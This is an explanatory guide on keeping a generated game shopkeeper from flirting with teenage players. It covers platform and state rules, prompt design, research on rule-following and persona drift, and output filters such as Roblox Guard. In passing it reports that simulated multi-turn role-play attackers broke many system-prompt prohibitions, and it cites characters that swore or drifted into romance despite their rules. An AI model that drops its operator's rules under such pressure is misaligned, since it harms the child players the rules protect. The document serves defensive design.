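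Roblox, a platform where users build games for one another, looks at how a conversation works more than at its subject. Roblox's *Games with Generative AI* requires a "Restricted" label, which closes a game to anyone under 18, if the game has "extended" AI interactions. Either of two features is enough:

- The game's main purpose is continuous conversation with an AI character, without a time limit.
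- The AI saves the context of a player's earlier conversations and loads it in later sessions.

Roblox gives the example of a game that is mostly about something else but has one AI character, which players can talk to for only a few minutes. If that character can refer back to last week's conversation, the whole game needs the label, whether or not that conversation was romantic.

This blunt rule will shut teenagers out of some harmless games, but developers can answer yes or no to whether it applies, whereas Epic's rule takes judgment. It also addresses a real risk, because memory can carry a drifting relationship from one session into the next. It doesn't make the remaining games safe, since a character with no memory and a five-minute limit can still flirt in her second reply. For those games, Roblox requires every reply to suit the game's ordinary content rating, and it instructs its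 own models to keep to a rating for all ages. Developers who use another company's model are responsible for what it writes and must send the text through Roblox's chat service. Roblox also promises not to punish players whose harmless messages get a reply that breaks the rules.

On Roblox, the studio would therefore lose every player aged 13 to 17 if the shopkeeper kept her memory. The studio could remove the memory and still let her recognise regulars. A count of past purchases comes from the game's records, not her conversations, so giving her the line "this customer has bought from you twelve times" seems to fall outside the second condition. Roblox might disagree if the studio used the same records to store facts that players had told her.

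### Companion laws in the United States

China's national rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. In the United States, most of the law on companion chatbots comes from the states. Irvin and colleagues counted twelve states with such laws by July 2026, though they note that the total depends on what counts as such a law. In late 2025, U.S. senators introduced a bill to ban chatbots for minors (Axios, *OpenAI unveils blueprint for teen AI safety standards*, 2025). A December 2025 executive order calls for a review of state AI laws, but child safety is one of its few exceptions, so state rules about minors and romance are less likely than most to be affected.

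California and Connecticut have laws that treat chatbot romance very differently. California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) has been in force since January 1, 2026, according to *New Laws 2026*. Some sections of Connecticut's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), or Public Act 26-15, took effect on October 1, 2026, including those on AI subscriptions and whistleblowers, but the sections on companions don't apply until 2027.

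| | California | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|
| Companion rules apply from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| What counts as a companion | A human-like chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over multiple interactions | A human-like chatbot that can sustain a relationship over multiple interactions |
| Romance with minors | No ban on romantic talk. The operator must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and against telling a minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct | The operator must have measures to prevent any romantic, erotic or sexually explicit interaction |
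| When the rules for minors apply | The operator knows the user is a minor | The operator knows or has reason to believe it |
| Who can enforce the rules | Anyone injured by a violation, for at least $1,000 per violation | Only the state's Attorney General |

The shopkeeper wouldn't break California's rules for minors by telling a 13-year-old "I was hoping it was you". She could even profess love to children repeatedly, provided that she sent no explicit pictures and didn't urge anyone to have sex. Those rules might change, because the California Legislature's *SB300* (2025) would rewrite the section that contains them. The state Senate sent an amended version of the bill back to committee in January 2026, so a studio should check the current text.

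Connecticut's list is longer, and parts of it resemble the Replika complaints. Besides romance itself, operators have to prevent a companion from trying to keep a minor talking through means such as excessive praise, building a romantic bond, acting lonely or hurt when the user wants to leave, and presenting a purchase as necessary to keep the relationship going. The rule about purchases needs care when a character's job is selling lamps. The legislature had in mind pitches like "buy the lamp if you want us to stay friends," not ordinary sales claims like "it'll last you the winter."

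The act forbids a company to offer a companion to minors unless it has measures that "meet or exceed industry standards", so a romantic advance that gets past good measures is probably not a violation in itself. The act never defines industry standards. Published rules such as OpenAI's ban on terms of endearment for teenagers could come to serve as evidence of those standards, even for companies that never agreed to the rules.

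"Reason to believe" is also a demanding test. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* notes that operators may have to consider contextual signals of age as well as what they know directly. A player who tells the shopkeeper about a maths test tomorrow may have given the studio such a signal. Because the studio admits players from the age of 13, it should expect some of them to be minors.

### Does the shopkeeper qualify for the game exemption?

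Both laws exempt some video game characters, in nearly the same words. The chatbot must be a feature of a video game, be limited to replies related to the game, and be unable to "discuss topics related to mental health, self-harm, sexually explicit conduct" or keep up a dialogue on other topics unrelated to the game. A character that meets these conditions doesn't count as a companion under either law, so none of the duties apply to it.

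Romance isn't on that list. As the texts stand, a character who flirts within the story, without sexual content, seems able to keep the exemption even when the player is a child. Irvin and colleagues more cautiously suggest that a strict reading could disqualify a game with AI romances. Still, the statutes name sexually explicit conduct, and a legislature could have added romance, as Connecticut's did two sections later. If this reading is right, the ban on romance with minors doesn't protect them from a flirtatious character in an otherwise well-confined game, so that protection has to come from the studio's own rule.

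The shopkeeper could lose the exemption more easily by responding kindly to a player's troubles. Suppose a player tells her that his parents are divorcing and he can't sleep, and she replies with several warm, sensible messages. She has now discussed a subject related to mental health and kept up a dialogue unrelated to lamps. Irvin and colleagues describe a similar character, a bartender in a virtual tavern who responds to whatever players tell him, and consider his status uncertain.

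They also point out that "cannot" suggests a technical barrier, not just a policy. No language model can meet that standard if it is taken literally, because a rule only makes a reply less likely. The AI Darth Vader in *Fortnite*, for example, swore despite rules against it. But under a literal reading the exemption would cover almost no generated characters, and courts generally avoid readings that make a provision useless. A court would more likely ask whether the studio had built serious barriers and whether they usually worked, though nobody can be sure until a case comes up.

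They also worry that a regulator might refuse to treat a character as "a feature of a video game" if an outside company's model generates the lines, as Google's did for Vader. This worry seems less well founded, because neither exemption has a condition about who built the technology. Connecticut's act also excludes companies that supply a model but don't have sole control over how it is offered to the public. That exclusion only makes sense if the legislature expected other businesses to build on such models. In practice, responsibility falls on the studio rather than its supplier.

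Where players can reach the character matters more. Irvin and colleagues advise publishers to keep AI characters inside the game, because a version on a phone app or messaging service looks more like a companion. They also note that New York and Nebraska have no exemption for games. A studio that sells nationally would have to check the shopkeeper against those states' definitions, regardless of what she talks about.

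A chatbot with no memory of earlier sessions may not be a companion under the statutes, because it can't easily "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". The statutes don't say whether two conversations on the same evening count as multiple interactions, so this argument is helpful but not safe to rely on. Leaving out stored conversations still improves the chatbot's position under Roblox's rules and both states' laws.

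Roblox requires AI models to encourage players who express thoughts of self-harm to seek support. This requirement is hard to reconcile with the exemption, because a character that "cannot discuss" self-harm may be unable to respond. The studio could have the game itself detect such messages, pause the scene and show a helpline number outside the fiction, so that the player gets help without the character discussing self-harm.

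### A written rule for the shopkeeper

The studio could start with a one-sentence ban saying that she never expresses or accepts romantic or sexual interest in a player, whatever age the player claims. That sentence satisfies Epic's rule and goes further than California's. It doesn't settle the hard cases, so the studio adds borderline examples, as OpenAI does. The examples below are invented.

| Situation | Allowed | Not allowed |
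|---|---|---|
| A regular arrives after midnight | "You again! Lamps are on the left." | "I was hoping it was you." |
| A player says he loves her | "You love a discount. Rope or lamp oil?" | "I love you too, but keep it quiet." |
| A player asks about her husband | "Twenty years, and he still can't coil a rope." | "I could be persuaded to forget him." |
| A player says goodbye | "Mind the wet steps." | "Don't go. It's so lonely here without you." |
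| A player hesitates over a price | "It'll outlast your boat." | "Buy it, or I'll think you don't care about me." |

The last two rows would belong in the rule even if the studio didn't object to romance, because they correspond to techniques on Connecticut's list. Under the second row, if the player starts a romantic exchange, she makes a joke and returns to business. A simple ban leaves her response unclear. A refusal worded like a customer-service notice would also obey the rule, but it would spoil the character and might embarrass a 13-year-old who was only being silly.

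The studio still has to decide whether the harbour shopkeeper can say "my dear". OpenAI doesn't allow its teenage version of ChatGPT to say it, but the writer thinks a shopkeeper like her would say it constantly. The phrase gives her more personality, but someone would have to make a judgment call each time it appears beside something warmer. The rule is easier to enforce without it, and she can call people "traveller" or "captain" instead. Dropping it is probably the better choice for a game with players of 13. The studio should record the decision with a date, so that a reviewer reading last month's conversations knows which version of the rule applied.

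## Designing prompts and interactions that keep a character in scope

Once the studio has a written rule against romance, it still has to get a language model to follow it. Adding the rule to the shopkeeper's system prompt is the obvious step, but most of that prompt describes who she is, and the description can undo the rule. Suppose her first prompt reads as follows (this wording and the better version below are invented):

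> You are a strikingly beautiful shopkeeper with a playful smile. You are warm and charming and love getting to know your customers. Never turn a customer down, and keep them talking. Do not flirt. Do not say "darling", "sweetheart" or "my love". Do not discuss anything inappropriate.

The first three sentences describe someone who would flirt with anybody, which the last three forbid. "Never turn a customer down" also applies to a player who asks for a kiss. The prompt doesn't mention what she knows, so nothing in it steers the model away from helping with homework. "Inappropriate" doesn't define the limits, so the model has to infer them.

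### A better prompt, part by part

Epic Games advises *Fortnite* creators to divide a character's prompt into sections such as identity, motivations and dialogue, so that the model can refer to each one more effectively. The writer can also often trace an unwanted reply to one section and change only that section. To find the cause, a creator can click on a test reply in Epic's editor to see which prompt triggered it and which earlier messages influenced it, according to Epic Games' *Using the Prompt Editor Tool in Unreal Editor for Fortnite*.

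| Part | Better wording | Unwanted reply it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | "You have run the harbour shop for thirty years. You are brisk, nosy and proud of your stock." | Flirtation that comes from "beautiful" and "playful smile" |
| Motives | "You want to sell sound goods and hear the town's news. When customers have what they need, you get back to work." | Agreeing to anything, or pleading with a player to stay |
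| Knowledge | "You know your goods, today's prices and town gossip. You have never heard of anything outside this world." | Homework help and other off-topic answers |
| Relation to the player | "Players are customers. Regulars become friends and never more than that, whatever they tell you about themselves or about you." | Declarations of love, and romances built on a false backstory |
| Refusal in character | "If a player courts you, make one dry joke and go back to the shop. If they carry on, you have stock to count." | Playing along, or a refusal that sounds like customer service |
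| Sample lines | "You again! Lamps are on the left." "You love a discount. Rope or lamp oil?" | Warmth that drifts into endearments |

The sample character in Epic Games' *Create a Persona in Unreal Editor for Fortnite* is a fortune teller in her forties who wears a fringed bandana and a long dress. A better version of her prompt would leave out her appearance, since players can see her, though a plain description would probably be safe too. The prompt also includes a good way for her to refuse in character, which is to blame the stars when she can't see a client's future. She can decline any question that way.

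The clause "whatever they tell you about themselves or about you" is there because of players like the one in *Where Winds Meet* who seems to have lied to an NPC about her husband.

The sample lines come from the "allowed" column of the studio's written rule. The forbidden lines help human reviewers, but the writer should probably keep them out of the prompt. A line such as "I was hoping it was you" would add a flirtatious sentence in her voice to the text that the model continues. The prompt follows Epic Games's advice to repeat essentials by stating the limit on friendship under her relation to the player and again, in effect, in the refusal. Less important facts need only one mention. In an earlier version of its guide, Epic Games warned that a long list of facts can slow the character's replies.

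A little evidence suggests that this kind of structure helps. *Talk Less, Call Right* (2025) describes an entry in a competition for role-playing dialogue agents, which tended to talk too much and misuse the tools that trigger actions. A prompt with a character card and a "scene contract", combined with strict rules on tool use, scored 0.571, against 0.519 for the basic prompt. It also did better than automatically optimised prompts. The gain is modest, and some of it presumably came from the tool rules rather than the character card.

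### Do models obey "never"?

The weak prompt lists three forbidden endearments. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested this kind of instruction on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. He wrote 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France, and told the model not to use that word. The chance that it used the word anyway depended on how likely it had been to say it without the ban. If that original probability is $P_0$, the fitted chance of a violation is

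$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,2.95-2.76P_0}}$$

At $P_0 = 0.5$, for example, the forbidden word appears about 17% of the time. In the actual samples, the violation rate rose from 5% for the least expected words to 44% for the most expected, though individual prompts varied widely around these averages.

Naming a word in a ban can also make it more likely, as happened in 27% of the failures. When Rana's averages for successes and failures are combined, the ban lowered the probability of words that started at 80% or higher by about 56 percentage points. For words that started below 20%, it had no benefit on average and may have raised the probability slightly. Bans are therefore useful mainly against words the model was already likely to say.

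*Don't Say It!* (2026) reports more favourable results. Models had to describe a target word without using certain other words, as in the party game Taboo. When they weren't told which words were forbidden, they avoided those words in only 25–34% of descriptions. When told, Google's small Gemma 3 4B complied 96–98% of the time, depending on the set-up, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b complied 87–92% of the time with reasoning on, but 72% with it off. These results can be reconciled with Rana's because the forbidden words in Taboo are ones a model would naturally use, which is where bans help most, and because a description leaves more ways around a word than a one-word answer does.

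This is a reason to fix the shopkeeper's description first. Once "beautiful", "charming" and "keep them talking" are removed, "darling" should be rare enough that banning it by name gains little. If tests show that the model still says it often, the writer can add the ban then. A list of banned endearments would be incomplete anyway, because flirtation needs no particular word. Neither study measured flirtation.

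Company rules are usually broader than a list of words. Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues (2025), in *Pluralistic Behavior Suite*, put 300 invented business policies into system prompts and tested 1,100 prohibitions from them on six models. A single request for forbidden help succeeded 0.2–3.9% of the time, depending on the model. Without the policy in the prompt, the rate of clear violations was 10–19%. Starting with two to four innocent questions made little difference for most models, though the smallest Llama model's rate rose from 3.9% to 7.9%.

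The figures were far higher when another model played a determined user, planning up to five strategies of up to seven turns each and adapting to each reply. At least one strategy then broke 25% of the prohibitions on GPT-4o and 84% on the weakest model. Role-play was among the most effective strategies, which is a problem for a product that consists of role-play. The attack figures are rougher than the others because the automated judge agreed only moderately with human annotators, and all six models are now old. Even so, the difference is large enough to be informative, and a clear prohibition seems to work against most players who ask once but much less well against a player who keeps trying.

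Adding rules to a system prompt can also make a model less likely to follow them all. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) took the system prompt of a real adventure game and added between one and 20 simple rules of the form "if this happens, say that". The models followed a few rules reasonably well, but their pass rates fell towards zero as the number approached 20, even though no user tried to trick them and no rules conflicted. Part of such a decline is simple arithmetic. A model that follows each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, follows all of five rules 77% of the time and all of 20 only 36% of the time. Newer models probably handle more rules, but the studio still has a reason to keep its list short. The real prompts that Mu and colleagues collected had 5.1 rules on average. A prompt for a duck named Carlos, who may only quack,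 had seven rules, four of which protected the same secret.

### Rules that fade during a conversation

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 11 models followed rules over 50 turns. The rules, taken from real users' requests, concerned form and style, such as a 100-word limit. Between the first and last turns, average compliance fell by 26% when models were given one rule at the start, by 38% when they were given three at the start, and by 63% when the three were added at intervals.

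The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost up to 12% with a single rule and 40% when rules accumulated. Wccftech's *Fortnite UEFN Gets AI-Powered NPC Conversations* reports that Epic built its *Fortnite* characters on this model in April 2026, although Epic's current documentation refers to models Epic hosts itself.

When a new rule replaced an old one, compliance returned to its first-turn level and then declined again, more steeply than before. This suggests that a mid-conversation reminder would help, but Canaverde and colleagues didn't test repeating the same rule. In the off-topic study by Lei and colleagues, a reminder placed after the user's question greatly improved Llama-3.3's refusals. The rules in *SEQUOR* came from the user rather than a system prompt, and none concerned content, so the studio may see different percentages for a ban on romance.

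*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested characters set by a system prompt. Seven models played eight fictional figures, including a vampire and the computer HAL 9000, for more than 100 rounds. The models gradually lost the characters' knowledge and manner of speaking, and lost them faster when users asked for practical help than when they asked the characters about themselves. The replies became more like those of the same model with no character. The conversations fitted easily within the models' limits on text length, so the models still had the instructions.

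On this evidence, a shopkeeper late in a long conversation is more likely to turn into a helpful assistant who answers homework questions than into a lover. Lu and colleagues did see a Llama model drift into romance, but it was talking to a simulated user who was becoming attached to it, whereas Luz de Araujo and colleagues used questions prepared in advance, so the two findings are compatible. The direction of drift probably depends on what the player wants from the shopkeeper.

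A system prompt doesn't help every model equally. In *One Battle After Another* (2025), another test of long conversations, removing the system prompt made Gemini 3 Pro last nearly five fewer turns, but Llama 4 did slightly better on one measure.

### Changing the character while the game runs

In *Fortnite*, a creator's code can add or remove parts of the prompt during a round. Epic Games (2026) suggests using this to tell a character about a player's statistics or the state of the world. The harbour game could add "It is past midnight and you are closing" at the right hour and remove it at dawn. If the town holds a lovers' festival for one evening, the code should remove any line about it afterwards so that it doesn't affect her replies for the rest of the week. The code could also restate the limit on friendship every ten replies.

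A character's reply can also carry information that the player never sees. Epic calls this structured output, and Epic Games' *Drive Gameplay with Structured Output in Unreal Editor for Fortnite* explains how it works:

1. The creator defines named fields, each with a type (a number, a yes or no, a choice from a list) and a sentence telling the model what to put there.
2. The creator also describes when the model should fill them in, which can be with every reply.
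3. The model writes its reply and fills in the fields.
4. The game's code reads the values and acts on them, for example by opening a door for a player who knew the password.

The studio could define a field for what the player is doing, with the values "buying", "chatting" and "courting". After two replies marked "courting", the game would have the shopkeeper turn to another customer and end the conversation. A writer can approve that ending in advance, unlike a generated refusal. The model still chooses the value, so it may mark "love you, bye!" as courting, but cutting short a chat about lamps by mistake does little harm.

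Epic also suggests letting the character decide whether an item is worth its price, and its sample code has the model report the character's feelings about the player. A studio that wants to keep romance out should be careful about combining these, because if the shopkeeper's feelings affect her prices, players will soon work out that charming her gets them a discount. The game should calculate prices from its own records.

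Epic Games' *Publish Islands with LLM Conversations Starting July 30* (2026) announced ready-made voices and personas for 36 *Fortnite* characters, some of which creators would no longer be able to edit. Seventeen characters are currently locked against editing. Creators can't write their own version of Agent Jonesy or Peely, but players meet the same version on every island, and no creator can give these characters a bad prompt. Players can still provoke them.

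### Ubisoft's bounded conversation

Ubisoft's team took a looser approach in its NEO NPC prototype. Virginie Mosser, its narrative director, told a reporter that the characters can act freely within limits that narrative and game designers set.

GamesIndustry.biz's *Ubisoft* describes how two characters responded when a reporter went off topic. The reporter had to plan a break-in with a character called Iron and tried to persuade her to do it in a pub. She agreed that they would be more relaxed there, but said they needed to focus. When the reporter complimented another character, Bloom, on his shirt, he said he had bought it in a thrift shop for $8. The reporter wanted to go there, and the two ended up discussing whether the shop was a cover for their enemies.

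Both characters accepted the player's remark and then connected it to the mission. This is friendlier than a refusal, and it gives the player something to do next. But it could be risky with romance. If the shopkeeper says dinner sounds lovely but she has lamps to sell, she turns the player down while encouraging another try. Her joke about discounts is safer because it doesn't accept the premise.

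Ubisoft also distinguishes between antagonising a character and insulting it. A player who argues with Iron about her plan is taking part in the scene, so she should argue back. Filters should catch abuse, and the character then stops cooperating. The studio needs a similar distinction for affection. "You're my favourite shop in town" deserves a warm answer, while "be my girlfriend" should get the joke. A character who treated both as misconduct would punish players for being nice.

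Mosser's team adjusted the characters after watching people test them, including people who flirted. If Bloom, who is meant to be welcoming, reacts badly to an insult, Mosser edits his character sheet to make him more peaceful. A reporter's demo session can show how the steering is supposed to work, but Ubisoft hasn't published how often it fails or whether it still works when someone spends an hour trying to get around it.

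### Limits outside the prompt

Some limits work whatever the model writes, and each takes something away from the player.

**Short sessions.** The game could end each conversation after ten replies, as Microsoft limited Bing to six turns. This gives the model less time to drift from its rules and the player less time to push the character out of its role. The limit also cuts off good conversations, such as a player's long story about a shipwreck. The studio can make the cutoff less abrupt by giving it a cause in the game, like a queue of customers, but players will notice if the cause is always the same.

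**No lasting memory.** If the game saves nothing between sessions, as in *Fortnite*, flirtation in one session can't affect the next. This is a serious drawback for a character who is supposed to have regulars, because she greets a player of six months as a stranger. Giving her a purchase count from the game's records helps a little, but she still won't remember earlier conversations well enough to ask about a voyage the player mentioned.

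**Fixed replies.** For a few subjects, the game can replace the model's reply with text that somebody has checked. If a *Fortnite* player expresses thoughts of self-harm, Epic Games has its characters direct them to professional help. A fixed reply sounds the same every time and may be a poor answer to what the player wrote. It can also interrupt harmless play, for instance when a player asks which potion would kill a dragon. These drawbacks are clearly worth accepting for self-harm, but a handful of fixed jokes in response to mild flirtation would soon become tiresome.

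**Choices instead of free text.** The model could write three or four lines for the player to choose from, then answer the chosen one. Players could no longer type a false backstory or a carefully worded provocation, which would remove most of what the simulated attackers in the study by Varshney and colleagues relied on. The studio would have to apply its romance rule to the choices as well, or the game might offer a line such as "Tell her she has beautiful eyes". This limit takes the most away from players, who could no longer ask the shopkeeper about ketchup or try to turn her vegan. Much of the fun that players of *Where Winds Meet* reported came from inventing such things to say.

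For a game with 13-year-old players, the first three limits seem worth having in some form. Free text is the main attraction of a generated character, so the studio should probably remove it only if tests show the other measures aren't enough.

### Is a bounded character worth generating?

The studio may not need a model. If the shopkeeper is only allowed to discuss lamps, prices and gossip, a writer could produce a few hundred good lines for her, with no risk of an unplanned romantic reply. Epic still offers creators a device for this kind of scripted conversation.

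The best evidence on what players notice comes from a small study. Figueiredo and Elumeze (2025), in *Symbolically Scaffolded Play*, built a detective game whose three characters ran on GPT-4o. Ten people played it twice, once with detailed prompts full of rules and once with brief descriptions. Their ratings on 28 questions did not differ reliably between the two versions. Some players called the detailed version "steady" but "on-rails", and the brief one "livelier" but at times confusing. Ten players are too few to rule out a difference that would matter commercially, and delays and speech-recognition errors may have hidden the effect of the prompts.

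The researchers then tried a more structured prompt, using a GPT-4o judge instead of players. The character who hands out the player's task became more consistent. The suspects, who have to improvise alibis, became less varied and less relevant, and their relevance score fell from 3.50 to 2.85 on a four-point scale. The paper is inconsistent about whether the decline applied to both suspects or mainly to one. Tight structure therefore seems to work well for characters who give information but not for those whose improvisation makes them interesting.

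The shopkeeper does some of both. Her prices and directions should come from the game's data, because improvising them would only produce mistakes. Her gossip benefits from a model, because a player can bring up anything that has happened in town and get an answer that fits. The ban on romance takes away very little of that. The exchange about Bloom's shirt and thrift shop stayed within Ubisoft's boundaries, and nothing in the shopkeeper's prompt would prevent a similar one about a lamp. Limits on subjects take away more, so the studio can be strict about her relationship with the player and fairly relaxed about what they discuss, as long as it belongs to the harbour. If players use her only to buy rope, the sceptic is right and the studio should write her lines by hand.

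## Filters on what users say and what the model replies

A good prompt makes the harbour shopkeeper less likely to flirt, but at four million replies a day she will still do it sometimes. A filter gives the studio a chance to stop such a reply before the player sees it. Unlike activation capping, which alters the model's calculations while it is writing, a filter works on text, so a studio can use one even with a rented model.

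### Word lists, classifiers and written rules

The simplest filter is a word list. The studio enters "darling", "love" and "kiss", and software flags any line that contains one of them. The check takes almost no time, and anyone can see why the software flagged a line. But it would also flag a customer's request for a love potion and miss "I was hoping it was you", which contains none of the words.

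A trained classifier instead learns from thousands of lines that people have labelled acceptable or unacceptable. Training adjusts the classifier until its outputs match the labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that such a classifier is never given the labellers' rule and has to infer it from what the flagged lines have in common. Classifiers are fast and cheap to run, and one trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform more flexible methods. But if the studio changes its mind about whether "my dear" is acceptable, it has to relabel the examples and train the classifier again.

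A ready-made classifier covers only the categories its makers chose. Google's ShieldGemma has four, which *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) lists as sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate speech and harassment. A polite declaration of love to a 13-year-old doesn't fit any of them.

The studio can also give a second language model its written rule and ask whether a given text breaks it. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard for this purpose in October 2025. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends an instruction, definitions, criteria for what violates the rule and what doesn't, and short examples of each. It advises against words like "generally", and says rules of 400–600 tokens worked best in early tests. The studio's table of allowed and forbidden lines fits this format well. The writer kept the forbidden lines out of the shopkeeper's own prompt in case they made her more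 likely to say them, but they are safe to use here because the checking model doesn't write replies to players. If the studio later bans "my dear", it only has to edit the rule.

This flexibility takes a lot of computing. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used up to 16% of OpenAI's total. The model may also fail to apply the rule it was given. According to *LPG* (2026), filters that reason freely before deciding tend to process the policy superficially and rely on what they learned about safety in training. This could be a particular problem with romance, because a model trained to look for danger may not flag a shopkeeper who misses a customer. The studio should test its filter on lines that are harmless by most standards but break the studio's rule.

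### Where a filter sits and what happens after a flag

Roblox offers developers a service that generates NPC dialogue. Roblox's *[Beta] Introducing Text Generation API* says the company monitors developers' system prompts, players' messages and the model's replies. A filter on players' messages can stop a provocation before the model answers it, but it can't help when the shopkeeper flirts with a player who only asked about rope. A filter on replies can catch flirtation whatever caused it, so it matters more for this studio. It also needs to read the player's message, because "Yes, tonight" is an ordinary answer to "Are you open late?" but a romantic one to "Will you come home with me?"

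The crudest response to a flagged line is to block it. Roblox replaces forbidden text in players' chat with # characters, but *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (Kaushik and Hasan, 2026) found that the meaning often remained clear from the surrounding words. In a spoken scene, a blocked line would leave an awkward silence. The game could instead play a line that a writer has approved, or have the model generate another reply. A new reply sounds more natural than an approved line, and will usually work if the flagged one was a chance result of random sampling. It is less likely to work after half an hour of romantic conversation, because the model is still continuing that conversation. Either way, the software should delete the rejected reply from the history, or the next reply will follow on from it.

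If the player keeps courting her, the game can change the subject with an event, such as a ship arriving, or end the conversation. How drastic the response should be depends partly on how often the filter is wrong.

### Why most flags can be false

Suppose 0.1% of the shopkeeper's 400,000 daily conversations contain unwanted romance. The filter catches 95% of those conversations (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of the others (its false positive rate). These rates are invented. Of the 400 conversations with unwanted romance, the filter catches 380 and misses 20. It also flags 3,996 of the other 399,600, so only 380 of its 4,376 flags, or about 9%, are correct.

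In general, if $b$ is the share of conversations that are bad, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false positive rate, the share of flags that are right (the precision) is

$$\text{precision}=\frac{rb}{rb+f(1-b)}$$

When $b$ is tiny, the second term in the denominator dominates, and most flags are false alarms even with a good filter. If each flag ended the conversation with the shopkeeper, nearly 4,000 players a day would be cut off by mistake. If it only replaced her line with a joke about discounts, few of them would notice. A single flag is therefore enough to justify a mild response, but not to punish the player.

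A second check can improve precision considerably. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers with high recall to flag content about subjects such as self-harm, then has a slower reasoning model review what they flag. The following table compares a few arrangements of filters for the shopkeeper. The second filter has the same 95% recall and 1% false positive rate as the first, and their mistakes are unrelated. The "loose" filter has 99% recall and a 5% false positive rate.

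| Arrangement | Bad conversations caught | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | 380 | 20 | 3,996 | 9% |
| One filter, then a second check of what it flagged | 361 | 39 | 40 | 90% |
| Loose filter, then a second check of what it flagged | 376 | 24 | 200 | 65% |
| Two filters, either of which can flag | 399 | 1 | 7,952 | 5% |

The loose filter with a second check seems the best choice. The slower model reads only about 20,000 conversations, 5% of the total, and the studio catches nearly as many bad ones as it would with a single filter.

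Real filters are unlikely to make unrelated mistakes, though. The chance that filters A and B both miss a conversation is

$$P(\text{both miss})=P(A\text{ misses})\times P(B\text{ misses}\mid A\text{ missed})$$

If the mistakes are unrelated, both filters miss 5% of 5%, or one conversation in 400. But the 20 conversations that the first filter misses will probably be the subtle ones, with no pet names or mention of love, so a similar filter is likely to miss them too. If the second filter misses 16 of those 20, the studio still misses 16 a day. False alarms can overlap too. If the second filter also wrongly flags half of the first filter's 3,996 false alarms, 1,998 remain, and only about 15% of the flags are right instead of 90%. A studio can measure the overlap by running both filters on the same labelled conversations and counting the mistakes they share.

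### Roblox Guard 1.0

Roblox built a filter for its text generation service and released it for others to use. It is a guard model, meaning a language model trained to act as a filter. Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, explain how they made it from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They trained that model further on 384,233 examples. About 55% came from three public collections of safety data (Aegis, WildGuard and BeaverTails), and the team generated the rest in three steps:

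1. A language model read Roblox's policies and wrote scenarios designed to get a chatbot to break them.
2. Three small models replied to the scenarios.
3. Larger models judged whether each exchange broke the policy.

The team compared these judges with GPT-4o. Measured against human experts, GPT-4o had a recall of 90% and wrongly flagged 9% of acceptable items, so some of the labels that Roblox Guard learned from were probably wrong. Many training examples also contained a short rationale. The team varied the order of rationale, verdict and category so that the model wouldn't depend on one format.

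Roblox's policy has 25 categories, including profanity, political figures, paid random items, and "Romantic and Sexual Content", so the filter was at least trained to recognise romance. Nandwana and colleagues also say that dating may be an acceptable subject in a product for adults but not in one for children.

They tested the filter on 2,872 prompts and replies that Roblox staff had produced by attacking a model. Three experts labelled each pair, and at least two had to agree. The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision $P$ and recall $R$:

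$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

On a test that uses Roblox's own categories, Roblox Guard scored 79.6%, compared with 66.3% for GPT-4o, 55.5% for ShieldGemma and 3.5% for Llama Guard 3. Roblox Guard had been trained on those categories, and its score fell to 20.3% when the team left the generated examples out of its training data. A studio whose rules differ from Roblox's shouldn't expect a similar advantage. On public tests, Roblox Guard had the best score on BeaverTails, but on XSTest, which checks for exaggerated caution about harmless requests, it scored 86.4% against 94.9% for the best filter.

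The main gap for the shopkeeper is that Nandwana and colleagues don't give a score for each category. Only 99 of the 2,872 items were romantic or sexual, and the test doesn't separate the two. If the filter caught 80% of those 99, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points. The items are also single exchanges, so they don't test whether the filter would detect a romance that develops over an hour.

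The F1 score is also hard to translate to a live game, because 31% of the test items broke the rules, a far larger share than in the shopkeeper's conversations. A filter with 80% recall and a 9% false positive rate would have an F1 score of about 80% on that test. In the shopkeeper's conversations, the same filter would catch 320 bad ones a day and wrongly flag about 36,000 good ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be right. Roblox Guard may well do better than this, but the studio can't tell from its F1 score alone.

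### A guard model that takes the developer's rules

In August 2026, NVIDIA introduced a smaller guard model that accepts rules written in ordinary language. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes how it was built from Google's Gemma 3 4B and trained in 12 languages. The model reads the user's message, any image, the chatbot's reply and the developer's rules. Its training data included examples of chatbots required to stay on an assigned subject, so a studio could try it on homework questions as well as on romance.

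The model can give a verdict directly or first write a short explanation that a developer can inspect. On two tests of custom rules, its average F1 score was 0.85 in both modes, slightly ahead of the best competing model's 0.83. The explanations are more useful for finding why a flag was wrong than for raising accuracy. Alibaba's text-only Qwen3Guard did a little better on ordinary text safety tests, which the model wasn't mainly designed for.

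Some other guard models can also work from a developer's rules. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) describes running Llama Guard 4 with the social network Bluesky's categories in place of its own. The researchers asked another model, Shieldstral 1.0, ten separate questions about every post, one for each kind of harm, and used the highest score if it reached 0.5. Separate questions may make each decision simpler, but they require running the model ten times per post.

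A studio that ran both Roblox Guard and NVIDIA's model would have filters from two companies, but the filters might not be very independent. Roblox trained its filter on Aegis data, and NVIDIA adapted its categories from the same project. If the people who labelled that data paid little attention to mild romance, both filters could have the same weakness.

### Why romance is harder to filter than swearing

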